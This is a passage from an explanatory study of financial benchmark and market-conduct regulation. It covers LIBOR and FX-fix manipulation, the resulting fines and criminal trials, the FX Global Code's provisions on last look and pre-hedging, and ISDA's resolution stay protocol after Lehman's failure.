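An outsider had some chance of spotting lowballing by comparing a bank's submissions with what it paid to borrow elsewhere. Distortions made at traders' request were almost impossible to detect from outside, because they might be half a basis point and their direction depended on the bank's positions that day, which only the bank knew. The two practices also hurt different people. Lowballing pulled the rate down for long periods, which helped borrowers at the expense of lenders and investors. Traders pushed the rate up on some days and down on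 others, at the expense of whichever clients and banks had taken the opposite position.

### What the BBA required and who checked

The BBA's LIBOR Fixing Definition set out the question banks had to answer, the ten-minute window for answering it and the number of decimal places. Banks had to name the people responsible and submit without reference to one another's figures. The definition did not mention trading positions. Leggatt thinks the wording clearly left no room for a bank to consider its own commercial advantage, but a submitter had to infer this from a sentence about borrowing costs.

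Hardly anyone checked the banks' submissions. Thomson Reuters looked for gross errors, so it would catch a misplaced decimal point but not a move from 4.91% to 4.90%. A BBA committee on foreign exchange and money markets was responsible for the benchmark, but nobody systematically examined the controls inside the banks. Barclays had no controls specific to its submissions until December 2009. Its submitters worked on the desk that managed the bank's cash, and any derivatives trader could email them.

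The BBA was also poorly suited to police the banks. It lobbied for the same banks it was supposed to oversee, a conflict that many respondents pointed out to HM Treasury. It selected the panel and so had some power to exclude a bank, but it failed to identify, investigate or sanction the misconduct. In terms of the compliance condition, the chance of detection was low and the penalty was close to zero.

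The threat of losing business was weak too, because of the lock-in Awrey describes. Even after the scandal became public in 2012, HM Treasury saw no noticeable decline in LIBOR use, and most market participants who responded wanted to keep it in some form.

### The warnings of 2008

People outside the banks had doubts about LIBOR four years before the first fines. In April 2008 the *Wall Street Journal* reported suspicions among bankers that panel members were understating their borrowing costs. The BBA brought forward a planned review and threatened to remove any bank that had deliberately submitted false figures. In the same month a Barclays employee told an analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that the bank was not posting an honest rate.

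At the start of June, Timothy Geithner, then president of the New York Fed, sent the Bank of England a list of proposals, and the Bank passed them on to the BBA. He suggested stronger governance, a larger dollar panel and a random draw each day to decide which banks' figures would go into the calculation. Under the draw, a bank could not have known in advance whether its submission would be used, so it would have expected to gain less from a false one.

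The BBA finished its review later that year and did not adopt the random draw. It promised closer scrutiny of submissions, but kept the definition and continued to publish each bank's figure on the day. Under new terms of reference issued in July 2009, each bank was to base its submission on its own perception of what it paid for funds, and to use its knowledge of the market to give a fair and accurate figure when there were no offers. These terms described an honest estimate better, but the banks' trade body still policed them, and HM Treasury found the oversight inadequate three years later.

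Staff inside Barclays also raised concerns about LIBOR with the investment bank's compliance department three times in 2007 and 2008, and the FSA concluded that the department dealt with none of them effectively. Traders kept making requests until June 2009, months after the BBA completed its review.

### The fines and the Wheatley Review

Barclays settled on 27 June 2012. The FSA fined it £59.5 million, after a 30% discount for settling early. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) imposed a further $200 million and the Department of Justice $160 million, according to the FSA's *Barclays fined £59.5 million for significant failings*. The penalties totalled around $450 million. The bank's chief executive, Bob Diamond, resigned within a week. Larger settlements followed, including about $1.5 billion from UBS in December 2012 and $2.5 billion from Deutsche Bank in 2015. Banks paid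 authorities around the world roughly $9 billion in total over LIBOR and similar benchmarks.

After the Barclays settlement, the British government asked Martin Wheatley to review LIBOR. Wheatley was a managing director of the FSA and had been chosen to run its successor, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), so he brought expertise but had little independence from the FSA. The review's terms of reference covered how to reform LIBOR and punish abuse, but not what the FSA had done about the earlier warnings.

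The review appeared that September. It found that the people governing LIBOR were too close to the participating banks, that they had no adequate system of oversight, and that outsiders could see little of what they did. Wheatley nevertheless wanted to repair LIBOR instead of replacing it, because a quick switch could cause financial instability and a wave of lawsuits over existing contracts. The ten recommendations were:

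1. Make submitting to LIBOR and administering it regulated activities, with regulatory approval for key individuals and criminal penalties for manipulation.
2. Transfer LIBOR from the BBA to a new administrator, chosen by tender.
3. Require the administrator to scrutinise submissions, publish statistics and review whether the benchmark still meets users' needs.
4. Have banks support their submissions with transaction data immediately.
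5. Introduce a code of conduct for submitters, covering the use of data, internal controls, record keeping and external audits.
6. Stop publishing rates for currencies and periods with too few transactions to support them.
7. Publish individual banks' submissions only after three months.
8. Encourage more banks to take part, using powers of compulsion if necessary.
9. Encourage users to consider whether LIBOR suits their contracts, and what would happen if it were no longer available.
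10. Work with foreign authorities on the future of LIBOR and on principles for other benchmarks.

The changes to data and records would make it easier to catch a false submission. Under the new guidelines, a bank had to start from its own transactions, first in the market for unsecured loans between banks and then in related markets. It then considered trades it had seen others make, followed by quotes from third parties. It could rely on expert judgement alone only if there were no relevant transactions. An auditor could then ask why a submission differed from the trades behind it. This would help less in the currencies and periods where banks rarely lent to each other, since they would still have to use judgement.

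Delaying publication of the submissions would weaken the motive for lowballing, because nobody could read that morning's submission as a sign of distress. But it would also keep outsiders from noticing odd figures promptly, so more would depend on the administrator.

Wheatley proposed keeping private rule-making. His review argued that a private administrator would have more incentive than a public body to adapt LIBOR to users' needs. An oversight committee drawn from a wider group than the panel banks would be responsible for the code of conduct and could impose minor sanctions. More serious breaches would go to the regulator, which would also consider endorsing the code as guidance on its own rules.

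### Could regulators have acted sooner?

HM Treasury lends some support to the view that LIBOR failed because it lay outside the law. In 2012, neither submitting to LIBOR nor administering it was a regulated activity, so the FSA had no rules written for either and had to base its cases on their connection with business it did regulate. It also lacked the power to prosecute manipulation as a crime.

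But the FSA fined Barclays without waiting for new legislation. It relied on three of its general principles, which required regulated firms to act with due skill, care and diligence, to have adequate controls, and to observe proper standards of market conduct. The breaches it found went back to January 2005. Without reading any traders' emails, a supervisor could have discovered in 2006 that Barclays had no specific controls on its LIBOR submissions by asking the bank how it controlled them.

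Regulators had also heard about lowballing. An internal audit the FSA published in March 2013 identified 26 communications from the crisis period that referred to it directly. The FSA was busy trying to keep banks from collapsing at the time, and some of the information it received was poor. The notice against Barclays faults the bank's compliance department for not communicating clearly or fully enough with the regulator. Even so, the audit makes it hard to argue that nobody in authority could have known.

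Supervision and self-regulation both failed, and the failure of self-regulation may have contributed to the failure of supervision. Because a trade body ran LIBOR, regulators could treat doubts about it as the trade body's problem. Geithner's proposals went from one central bank to another and then to the BBA, perhaps the organisation least willing to confront the banks. Regulators had a better excuse for missing the traders' requests than for missing lowballing, since the published figures showed so little sign of the requests. But regulators had the power to demand the traders' messages, and the FSA eventually found large numbers of them.

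### A private code with a regulator behind it

The Financial Services Act 2012 made it a crime to give false or misleading information for setting a benchmark. From April 2013 the FCA regulated the submission and administration of LIBOR. That year the BBA cut the number of rates from 150 to 35, in five currencies. The exchange operator NYSE Euronext won the tender to take over LIBOR, for a reported price of £1. Intercontinental Exchange then bought NYSE Euronext, and its subsidiary ICE Benchmark Administration took over LIBOR in February 2014.

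The new administrator maintained a code of conduct for submitting banks, which the FCA approved as industry guidance in 2014. Market participants still wrote the detailed rules, but the regulator could now fine a bank over its submissions or ban the manager responsible, and the administrator was itself legally required to look for suspicious figures. These changes dealt with much of what had gone wrong under the BBA. They could not make banks lend to one another, and regulators eventually pushed the market to replace LIBOR.

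### The trials

The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes complex fraud in Britain, brought cases against 20 people between 2013 and 2019. Juries convicted seven and acquitted eleven, and two pleaded guilty. Tom Hayes, who had traded yen derivatives in Tokyo for UBS and then Citigroup, was the first to stand trial. In August 2015 a jury convicted him on eight counts, and the judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison, which the Court of Appeal reduced to 11. At a separate trial, a jury acquitted six brokers whom the SFO had named as his fellow conspirators.

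The offence of giving misleading information for a benchmark did not exist when Hayes was trading, so the SFO charged conspiracy to defraud, an old and very broad offence that judges had developed. Hayes's lawyers asked what duty a bank had owed when it made a submission, and to whom. The prosecutors replied that they were not claiming the BBA's text had imposed any legal duty, and they offered no evidence of a contract between the BBA and a panel bank. The crime they had to prove was therefore a dishonest agreement between Hayes and others to have banks submit false or misleading figures, not a breach of the BBA's rule.

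Leggatt contrasts this with the Takeover Code, another set of City of London rules, which governs bids for companies. Courts cannot directly enforce that code either, but a panel chaired by an eminent lawyer decides whether someone has broken it, and can censure offenders publicly or have regulated firms refuse to act for them in takeovers. The Court of Appeal has treated the code's provisions as close enough to legislation for judges to interpret them. In 2024 the same court thought the LIBOR text had a similar status, but the SFO had never argued this at Hayes's trial, and the Supreme Court saw no reason to settle the question afterwards.

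Defining a false submission was surprisingly difficult. A submitter might honestly believe that the bank could borrow at somewhere between 2.50% and 2.53%, and choose 2.53% because a trader had asked for a high figure. Hayes argued that he had only sought choices of this sort, within a range of legitimate answers. The trial judge told the jury that, as a matter of law, a submission could not be a genuine answer if trading advantage had played any part in it, even if the submitter would have chosen the same figure anyway. Hayes had never denied asking for helpful rates, so the jury had little left to decide except whether he had been dishonest.

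An American appeal court went to the other extreme in January 2022, when it reversed the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders, including the supervisor from the 2005 example. It held that a submission was not false if the bank could have borrowed at that rate, whatever the motive. Leggatt objects that an inflated submission could never be false under this test, because a bank can always find someone willing to lend to it at more than the market rate.

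The Supreme Court took a position between the two in July 2025. It held that a submission was false if it did not represent the submitter's real opinion of the borrowing rate, and that whether it did was a question of fact for the jury. A trader's request might be good evidence that the submitter had not believed the figure, but the judge could not tell the jury to draw that conclusion. The court unanimously quashed the convictions of Hayes and of Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader convicted over Euribor, though Leggatt wrote that there had been ample evidence on which a properly directed jury could have convicted either man.

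The Court of Appeal then quashed other convictions for the same reason. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, found nothing to distinguish the cases of five more traders and submitters from those of Hayes and Palombo, and the court quashed their convictions on 7 October 2026. CCRC (2026) gives their sentences as two to eight years. The SFO did not oppose the appeals and had already decided not to retry Hayes and Palombo, according to ABC News' *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed* (2026). Two days later the court quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader who had pleaded guilty. Harris-Davison (2026), in *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned*, reports that Bittar said he had pleaded guilty on the wrong legal basis, and that the judges would give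 their reasons later. By then the courts had overturned all seven jury convictions and one of the two guilty pleas.

The immediate cause was a mistake by judges, and a more careful direction to the jury might have saved some of the verdicts. But the BBA's wording made the cases difficult from the start because it required submitters to give an opinion. When several opinions are reasonable, a prosecutor has to prove what the submitter believed on a particular morning years earlier. A rule that banned traders from discussing submissions with submitters would have been much easier to enforce, because an email between them would itself have been the breach. Giving the BBA's text contractual force would not have been enough. A court had held that the Euribor code had contractual effect, but Palombo's conviction still failed because the charge concerned a lie, not a breach of contract. Even the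 offence created in 2012 requires a false or misleading statement, although recklessness about its accuracy is now sufficient.

Unlike Hayes, the banks never tested these arguments at trial. Barclays settled for a discounted fine under a principle that required proper standards of market conduct. The FSA could apply that principle to a submitter who had taken a trader's request into account, without proving that the submitter disbelieved the figure.

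## Currency trading codes before and after the 2013 scandal

Wheatley wanted banks to base their LIBOR submissions on real trades because opinions were too easy to distort. The main currency benchmarks were already based on real trades, but traders at some of the same banks tried to manipulate them too, and continued until October 2013, more than a year after Barclays paid its LIBOR fine. The currency market had had written voluntary codes of conduct since 1975.

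### Codes with nobody to enforce them

In a spot trade, two parties exchange currencies at today's rate and usually settle two business days later. Spot trading in Britain fell outside the FSA's detailed rules. Traders instead had a voluntary code, and from November 2011 the current version was the Bank of England's *The Non-Investment Products Code* (2011). Market practitioners drew it up with the Bank and the FSA, and several trade bodies, including the British Bankers' Association, recommended it to their members.

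Client confidentiality was already a concern before the scandal. FX Markets' *Bank of England Warns Market About Confidentiality Breaches* describes a letter in which the Bank reminded firms that an earlier London code required them to keep quiet about their counterparties. According to the FCA, the codes in force by the time of the scandal called confidentiality "essential for the preservation of a reputable and efficient market place", condemned manipulation, and said firms should manage the conflict between handling clients' orders and trading for themselves.

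Nobody had the job of finding breaches of the Bank of England's code. The code left compliance to each firm's internal controls, and a firm worried about another's conduct was supposed to take it up with that firm. This was a poor way to stop leaks, because the firm most likely to know about a leak is the one that received the information. The client sees at most a slightly worse price, which could have many other causes. The code warned that failing to follow it might lead the FSA to question a firm's integrity or competence, but the FSA could act only on breaches it learned about.

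### Moving the daily fix

Much of the misconduct concerned the 4 p.m. London WM/Reuters fix, an exchange rate calculated from trades in a short period around that time. Pension funds and asset managers use the fix to value their investments, so they often ask a bank to buy or sell currency at the fix, and the bank agrees before anyone knows the rate.

Suppose clients ask a bank to buy €500 million for them at the fix, and the bank buys the euros at an average price of $1.1000. If the fix comes out at $1.1005, the clients pay $550.25 million for euros that cost the bank $550 million, and the bank makes $250,000. If the fix is $1.0995, the bank loses $250,000. A dishonest trader can buy most of the euros early and then use a burst of purchases during the calculation period to raise the rate that clients pay. To outsiders, this looks a lot like ordinary hedging, because the bank has to buy the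 euros anyway and large purchases tend to push the price up even if the trader has no bad intentions.

A trader who tries this alone takes a risk, because another bank may be selling heavily at the same moment. Chat rooms reduced this risk. The FCA found that traders at competing banks formed tight-knit groups and shared information about their clients' activity, using code names. If everyone in a group had euros to buy, each could expect the fix to rise. If one had euros to sell, the others could buy them beforehand so that the sale did not pull the fix down. In its case against Barclays, the FCA quoted a trader who called the members of one chat room "the 3 musketeers" and added, "we all die together".

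Traders also tried to trigger clients' stop-loss orders, which tell a bank to trade once the market reaches a stated rate. When a client had asked to buy euros if the price rose to $1.1050, a trader could buy some at $1.1045, push the market up to $1.1050, and sell them to the client. The client might otherwise not have traded at all.

The Bank of England had some warning, because a group of senior London dealers chaired by a Bank official heard that firms were discussing their net orders in chat rooms before the fix. Matching opposite orders can be legitimate, since it leaves both banks with less to trade in the market. The FCA did not treat every such conversation as misconduct, but it held each bank responsible for controlling the risk, whatever the dealers' group had discussed.

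Citibank, for example, did not control misconduct on its London spot currency desk, where some of the people responsible for managing the business knew about it or took part in it. In August 2011 the bank learned that one of its currency traders outside London had shared confidential client information in a chat room. The bank responded to that incident, and it tightened its procedures for submitting benchmark rates after other banks were fined over LIBOR, but neither step dealt with the causes of the misconduct in London.

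In November 2014 the FCA fined five banks a total of £1.1 billion. The FCA's *Final Notices 2014/15* lists penalties ranging from £216 million for HSBC to £234 million for UBS. Reuters' *Regulators fine global banks 3.4 bln dollars in forex probe* puts the total for settlements with regulators in several countries at $3.4 billion. The FCA fined Barclays £284 million in a separate settlement in 2015.

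None of these fines was for breaching a code. The FCA's case against Citibank rested on a general principle that firms must take reasonable care to organise and control their affairs. The codes were useful as evidence that people in the market had long understood the risks of leaks and conflicts of interest.

### The FX Global Code

A joint review by the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA in 2014 and 2015 found that earlier codes had given traders little guidance, had been updated too rarely and had lacked "teeth" (FCA 2018). Measor writes that the British currency market had a code before the scandal, but traders didn't follow it. The review nevertheless recommended a new code.

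Central banks, working through the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which they own, wrote the new code with a group of dealers, investors and trading platforms. They published it as the FX Global Code in May 2017. The Global Foreign Exchange Committee (GFXC), whose members include central bankers and market participants from the main trading centres, has maintained it since. The code is therefore a hybrid rather than a pure industry code, although central banks also trade currencies and so were writing rules for themselves too.

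The Code has 55 principles on ethics, governance, trade execution, information sharing, risk management and compliance, and settlement. Some are general, such as the duty to act honestly, but the guidance on fixing orders is much more specific. The current wording, in the GFXC's *Outcomes of the Three-Year Review of the FX Global Code* (2025), allows a bank to add up its clients' orders and trade the net amount before, during or after the calculation period. The bank should not tell others that a particular client is dealing at the fix or, within seconds of the calculation period, trade more than its clients asked for in order to move the rate against them.

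A message naming a client would break this rule by itself, so a compliance officer who found one would not have to work out what the trader had believed. Most of the other examples still depend on intent. A bank that buys heavily just before the fix may be manipulating the rate or hedging a large order, and a written principle does little to help an outsider tell which.

To show that it follows the Code, a firm signs a Statement of Commitment declaring that it has taken appropriate steps, given the size and complexity of its currency business, to align its activities with the principles. The firm can keep the statement private, give it to counterparties or post it on a public register. The GFXC combines the registers in a global index.

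A global dealer and a manufacturer that only hedges its export earnings use the same statement, so each has to decide which principles matter to its business. According to the GFXC's *Minutes Global Foreign Exchange Committee Meeting* (2026), the Australian investment manager QIC set up a team from its legal, risk, trading and human resources departments and repeats the full assessment every three years. A dealer at Royal Philips reported that many of the company's procedures already matched the Code.

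No outside body checks these statements. In a GFXC (2024) survey, firms that had fully adopted the Code said this had taken them about ten months on average. A careless firm can skip that work and sign the same form, so the signature is a weak signal. Monaghan, an executive at a currency trading technology company, is more optimistic in *Is the Global Code Working?*, expecting firms that fall short to delay signing. Monaghan also points out that the person who signs is often a senior officer from outside the currency business, who then has a reason to ask what the traders are doing. That may well happen at large banks with strong compliance departments, but those are probably not the firms a client most needs to worry about.

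### Last look

Hardly anyone defends rigging the fix. Last look and pre-hedging have been more contentious, because many dealers regard them as a normal part of the business.

Last look is a dealer's right to refuse a trade after a client has accepted the dealer's price. Dealers show prices on several electronic platforms at once. If many clients accept at the same moment, or a very fast trader accepts a price that is already out of date, the dealer could take on a larger or worse position than it intended. The dealer therefore takes a moment to check that the client can pay and that the price is still current.

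This check can also work as a free option. Suppose a client agrees to buy €10 million from a dealer, and the market is equally likely to rise or fall by $0.0001 per euro while the dealer is deciding. Either move is worth $1,000 on this trade.

| Market move while the dealer decides | Dealer must honour the price | Dealer refuses only losing trades | Dealer refuses after a move either way |
|---|---|---|---|
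| Euro rises | −$1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Euro falls | +$1,000 | +$1,000 | 0 |
| **Dealer's average result** | **0** | **+$500** | **0** |

A dealer that refuses only losing trades makes an average of $500 per request at the client's expense. The client gets its euros when the price has fallen, but has to buy them elsewhere at a higher price when it has risen.

The dealer has also learned what the client wants to do. It could buy euros for itself while deciding, then refuse the trade and leave the client facing a higher price. The GFXC dealt with this in December 2017 by revising Principle 17. FinanceFeeds' *Bank of England commits to FX Global Code* explains that firms should no longer trade on information from a client's request during the last look window.

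The Code is less strict about one-sided refusals. Dealers should disclose whether price moves in either direction affect their decisions, but they do not have to treat the two directions alike. Disclosure may be enough for a large fund that records every refusal and can switch dealers, but it is less useful to a company that trades currency once a month and does not know whether its refusal rate is normal.

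### Pre-hedging

Pre-hedging happens earlier, when a dealer expects a client to trade but has not yet agreed a deal. If a client asks for a price on €200 million, a dealer may buy some of the euros immediately so that it has less to buy later. Principle 11 permits this if the dealer is trading on its own account, is open about the practice and does not intend to disadvantage the client.

Suppose the dealer buys €50 million at $1.1000, its purchase lifts the market to $1.1003, and it raises its quote to the client by the same $0.0003. The client pays an extra $60,000 on its €200 million order, while the dealer gains $15,000 on the euros it already holds. A dealer might reply that without pre-hedging it would have had to buy the full amount afterwards, and would have charged the client for the risk. That could be true of a particular trade, but the client never sees the quote it would have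 received if the dealer had waited. The argument is weaker when the client has asked five dealers for a price, because if all five buy in advance, the client bears the effect of five sets of purchases but trades with only one dealer.

In 2021 the GFXC revised the Code's provisions on anonymous trading, algorithms and settlement, and published separate guidance papers on last look and pre-hedging. Two years later, it asked in a survey whether the content of those papers should go into the Code. About 70% of respondents said no in each case, and 71% thought the Code should not change at all in 2024. The minority who wanted changes most often named Principles 17 and 11.

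The 2024 revision did not change either principle. It changed five others, on how trading platforms share data about clients, how firms carry out trades under standing instructions, and how they reduce the risk that one side pays and the other does not. Survey results supported the decision, but 53% of respondents came from the selling side of the market, which includes the banks that use last look and pre-hedging. The published results do not show how dealers and clients divided. Awrey's concern about insiders who write the rules seems relevant here, even though central bankers were involved.

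Securities regulators then took up pre-hedging themselves. The GFXC's *Minutes Global Foreign Exchange Committee Meeting* (2025) describe a presentation on the final report of the regulators' global association, the International Organization of Securities Commissions. The report sets out when pre-hedging might be acceptable and how dealers should handle disclosure, consent and conflicts of interest. Firms had endorsed the guidance but warned of difficulties in applying it.

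### Where enforcement comes from

The GFXC cannot fine a bank or bar it from the market. Some of the pressure to follow the Code comes from central banks as customers. Nearly all of them have signed it, and many expect the dealers they trade with to do the same. A large bank would not want to lose that business or explain to other clients why it had. A hedge fund that never trades with a central bank does not face this pressure.

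Private firms are less demanding. GFXC found in 2023 that 59% of respondents required or expected their counterparties to sign a Statement of Commitment, but only 8% required it. Asked what they would do about a counterparty that had not signed, 21% of those firms said they would trade with it less or stop altogether, 27% said it would make no difference, and most of the others said they would decide case by case. In *Are voluntary codes a route to enhancing conduct?*, AFME, a trade body for European banks, mentions refusing to deal with non-signers as one way for the industry to put pressure on them.

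British regulators provide a different sanction, aimed at individuals. Most staff at banks must observe "proper standards of market conduct", even in markets that the FCA does not otherwise regulate. The rule does not define those standards, so in July 2018 the FCA set up a process for recognising industry codes that do. A trader who follows a recognised code can generally expect to satisfy the rule, although there may be other ways to do so. Recognition follows a public consultation and lasts three years. The FX Global Code's current recognition runs until 3 November 2028, according to the FCA's *Recognised industry codes*.

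The FCA does not supervise firms against these codes, and has promised not to act solely because somebody breached one. It concentrates on serious harm and takes action against individuals only when they are personally to blame. In those cases, the Code helps to show what the trader should have known. This increases F in the compliance condition for the person making the decision. A trader may worry more about losing a career than about a fine that the bank's shareholders will pay. The effect on p is smaller, because the FCA still relies on firms to train and monitor their own staff.

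Whether the trader's employer has signed the Global Code makes little legal difference. The FCA regards recognised codes as relevant to everyone active in the market, and says that signatories are no more likely than others to be held accountable for a breach. An ISDA protocol, by contrast, changes contracts only for firms that sign it. The FCA's approach removes one reason not to sign the Global Code, but it also means that a firm risks little more by signing.

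The Central Bank of Nigeria's *Nigeria Foreign Exchange (FX) Code* (2024) is mandatory for firms in the Nigerian market. These firms have to assess their own compliance and report on it to the central bank, which can fine them.

### Would recognition make the codes compulsory?

Some firms suspected that Britain was heading the same way. In its response to the FCA's proposals, ISDA (2018) welcomed industry codes but thought parts of the text contradicted the promise to keep them voluntary. The FCA had written that its plans would improve its ability to act against misconduct, and that it "may not" take action over every breach of a code, which suggested that it might act over some. ISDA warned that firms would come to see recognised codes as having "quasi-regulatory status". It asked the FCA to make clear that compliance "remains truly voluntary in practice".

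According to the FCA's summary, other respondents feared that codes would become expected or even compulsory. AIMA (2018), a trade body for hedge funds and similar investors, joined the Investment Association, which represents fund managers, in asking the FCA to state that recognition was not simply a way to strengthen its enforcement powers.

ISDA also warned that if an ambitious promise could later count against firms, they might write "defensive codes" that were less useful to the market, or decide not to seek recognition at all. That would be a loss, since one attraction of a voluntary code is that it can ask for more than the law does. But the old London code had made demanding statements about confidentiality, and they did not prevent the chat rooms. A more cautious code may be worth more if traders expect someone to hold them to it.

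ISDA also opposed requiring firms to promise in their contracts to follow a market code, because it thought this could disrupt markets and create legal uncertainty. ISDA's own contract works because courts enforce it, but a judge can decide whether a payment arrived on time much more easily than whether a dealer was fair.

The FCA made two concessions. It said that recognition would not be a new basis for enforcement, and it decided not to proceed for now with a broader duty on firms to observe proper standards in unregulated markets, which critics had called regulation "by the backdoor". But the duty on individuals, which was already in force, remained. The Code is now voluntary only in a limited sense for a trader at a London bank, because a trader who ignores it must be ready to show that some other standard was just as good. A hedge fund outside Britain can ignore it much more easily.

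### Who has signed

The GFXC's global index had 1,328 entries in December 2024, 1,388 a year later and 1,549 in June 2026. Of the 161 entries added in 2026, 120 came from linking Indonesia's existing register to the index. The GFXC's chair acknowledged in June that growth had slowed.

These totals also overstate the number of firms, because several institutions file more than one statement (Lambert, 2024, *GFXC Meeting Completes Code Three-Year Review*). The GFXC itself warns about double counting in its figures. Banks accounted for 64% of entries at the end of 2025.

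Few hedge funds have signed the code. Lambert reports that a Bank of England official had signalled more pressure on them to sign. Slides from GFXC (2025) describe adoption as weaker among pension funds and smaller American banks too. Part of the problem may be the wording of the statement, which a GFXC working group found put off some investors. The committee supported a review of it. Hedge funds also have little incentive to sign, because dealers compete for their business and are unlikely to turn them away for not signing. A fund's investors probably care more about its returns than about how it trades currencies.

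### Has conduct changed?

In GFXC's 2023 survey, 83% of the 333 respondents said the Code had had a positive or very positive effect on the market, and 68% said their firms had fully adopted it, up from 59% in 2019. Adoption was much higher among sellers (80%) than buyers (51%).

Respondents also reported how often their firms saw particular kinds of good conduct from their counterparties. The percentages below exclude respondents who said a question did not apply to them.

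| Conduct of counterparties | Seen always or often |
|---|---|
| Appropriate handling of confidential information | 95% |
| Fair and transparent handling of orders | 94% |
| Prevention of manipulation | 85% |
| Transparency about last look | 79% |
| Transparency about pre-hedging | 76% |
| Transparency about mark-ups | 76% |

The result for confidentiality is encouraging, given what went wrong before 2013. But clients cannot normally see whether a dealer has passed on their orders, and many might have given equally good marks while the chat rooms were active. Clients gave some of their lowest scores on last look and pre-hedging, where their answers are likely to be better informed because they at least know what their dealers have disclosed.

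Respondents' experience of good conduct was broadly the same in 2023 as in previous surveys. This doesn't prove that the Code had no effect, because the GFXC ran its first survey in 2017, after the Code's launch, and would have missed any earlier improvement. The surveys also can't separate the Code's effects from those of everything else that happened after the scandal. The FCA dates the widespread use of chat rooms by Citibank's London spot traders to before January 2013, over four years before the Code appeared. The sample was also small where adoption was weakest, with only four hedge funds taking part. The GFXC launched a new survey in August 2026, with a deadline of 18 September, partly to help decide what the Code's 2027 review should cover (GFXC, 2026).

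Settlement is one area with some direct measurements. A bank that pays out dollars before it receives the yen it has bought can lose the whole amount if the other side fails in between. The Code encourages firms to use settlement systems that exchange both payments together. The GFXC strengthened this guidance in 2021, yet 84% of respondents to its 2023 survey had not changed their settlement processes as a result. Preliminary results from central banks' trial surveys, reported to the GFXC in December 2025, were in line with earlier estimates that 10% to 15% of trades settle without any such protection. Many firms may already have had good arrangements in 2021, and the tougher wording of 2024 was still new. Even so, these figures give little sign that the Code has changed how firms settle trades.

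Take-up of the GFXC's disclosure cover sheets has been low too. These are standard forms on which dealers and platforms summarise their practices so that clients can compare them. In 2023, 42% of respondents on the buying side had never heard of the sheets. The committee's data working group has since attributed the low take-up to low awareness and to the sheets being voluntary and separate from the Code.

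### The nearest measured test

The 2023 survey does not compare signatories with firms that have not signed, so it cannot show whether signing changes what a firm does. A simple comparison might mislead anyway, because the banks that paid the fines had more reason than most to sign a new code, and regulators were also watching them more closely.

King and Lenox could deal with this kind of problem when they studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, and found that its members cleaned up no faster than other firms. American plants have to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners belong to a trade association, so the researchers had the same measure for both groups over several years. Nobody publishes comparable figures for currency dealers, although a researcher could use platforms' and dealers' records to calculate how often each dealer refuses trades and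 how long it takes to decide.

The chemical industry results are a good reason not to treat a growing register as evidence of better conduct. They do not show that the Global Code has failed, because no regulator backed the chemical industry's rules as the FCA's conduct rule backs the Code for British bank staff. The comparison is closer for firms that the FCA's rule does not cover.

Auditors could check the Statements of Commitment, but this might fail in the same way as outside certification of Responsible Care members. Certification had no clear effect on the members' emissions, possibly because it tested management practices and not pollution. The steps that firms report taking under the Global Code are also mostly internal procedures, which an auditor could confirm without examining any trades. In GFXC's 2023 survey, 84% of firms that had adopted the Code or meant to do so had trained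 their staff in it or planned to, and 81% had written it into their policies or planned to. Only 27% mentioned linking it to staff performance reviews.

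## Moving a whole derivatives market at once, 2014 to 2023

Unlike signing the FX Global Code, signing an ISDA protocol amends a firm's contracts, so the number of signatures is a more direct measure of how far a market has moved. Two protocols were meant to change terms across most of the derivatives market. The 2014 protocol limited firms' rights to end contracts with a failing bank, and the 2020 protocol added a replacement for LIBOR to old contracts.

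### How close-outs worsened Lehman's failure

The holding company of the American investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The group had 209 subsidiaries in 21 countries and more than 900,000 derivatives contracts, according to *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* (Fleming and Sarkar, 2014).

Bankruptcy normally brings a stay, a freeze on creditors' claims, but American law largely exempts derivatives, so Lehman's counterparties could close out their trades immediately. Derivatives contracts also commonly had cross-default clauses, which let a client of one company in a group close out its trades because another company in the group had failed, even if the client was still being paid on time.

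Suppose a bank's subsidiary owes ten funds $10 million each. Given a few weeks, it could sell its assets for $100 million and pay everyone, but a quick sale would raise only $80 million. If five funds close out immediately and take $50 million, the other five share the remaining $30 million and get $6 million each. All ten would get their full $10 million if they all waited, but a fund that closes out first also gets its full $10 million, without having to trust the other nine to wait.

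Many of Lehman's counterparties terminated their contracts within weeks. Those that owed Lehman money typically kept their contracts open and suspended payment, as Metavante did, so Lehman paid out cash while less came in. The Federal Reserve Board's *Restrictions on Qualified Financial Contracts of Systemically Important US Banking Organizations* (2017), the rule that eventually followed, describes how the damage can spread when forced sales lower the value of similar assets at other firms, or when surviving parts of the failed group lose the trades that hedged their own risks.

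How much Lehman lost in this way is disputed. Roe and Adams (2015), in *Restructuring Failed Financial Firms in Bankruptcy*, argue that the terminations considerably reduced what was left for creditors from a portfolio thought to have a paper profit of more than $20 billion. Fleming and Sarkar cite an estimate that Lehman lost 70% of derivatives receivables worth $48 billion because it filed so abruptly. They also note a contrary view, reported by GAO, that the loss was not substantial because the court later overturned counterparties' overstated claims. Fleming and Sarkar estimate that by early 2014 creditors had recovered about 28% of what Lehman owed them, but some of the shortfall came from losses before the bankruptcy.

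### The right that signatories gave up

After the crisis, governments passed laws giving public authorities stronger powers to take over a failing bank, a process called resolution. Under these laws, counterparties have to wait briefly before closing out, so that the authority can move their contracts to a healthy company. But a court in another country might ignore the delay. In November 2013 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, wrote to ISDA, and ISDA developed a protocol that put the delay into the contracts themselves.

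The first part of the Resolution Stay Protocol commits signatories to respect certain countries' resolution laws, even if those laws would not otherwise apply to their contracts. The second part covers ordinary American bankruptcy. For example, a fund might have a swap with the London subsidiary of an American bank whose parent goes bankrupt in New York. A cross-default clause would let the fund close out that day, but the protocol makes it wait 48 hours, as ABI's *No Stay of Termination Without Legislation* explains. The fund loses that right altogether if the subsidiary keeps paying and a solvent company takes over the parent's guarantee.

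The fund can still end its contracts if the London subsidiary itself becomes insolvent or misses a payment. Even so, the document was awkward for ISDA, which had spent years persuading legislatures to protect close-out rights from bankruptcy law.

On 11 October 2014, ISDA (2014) announced that eighteen banks had agreed to sign:

- United States: Bank of America Merrill Lynch, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JP Morgan Chase and Morgan Stanley
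- Japan: Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ, Mizuho, Nomura and Sumitomo Mitsui
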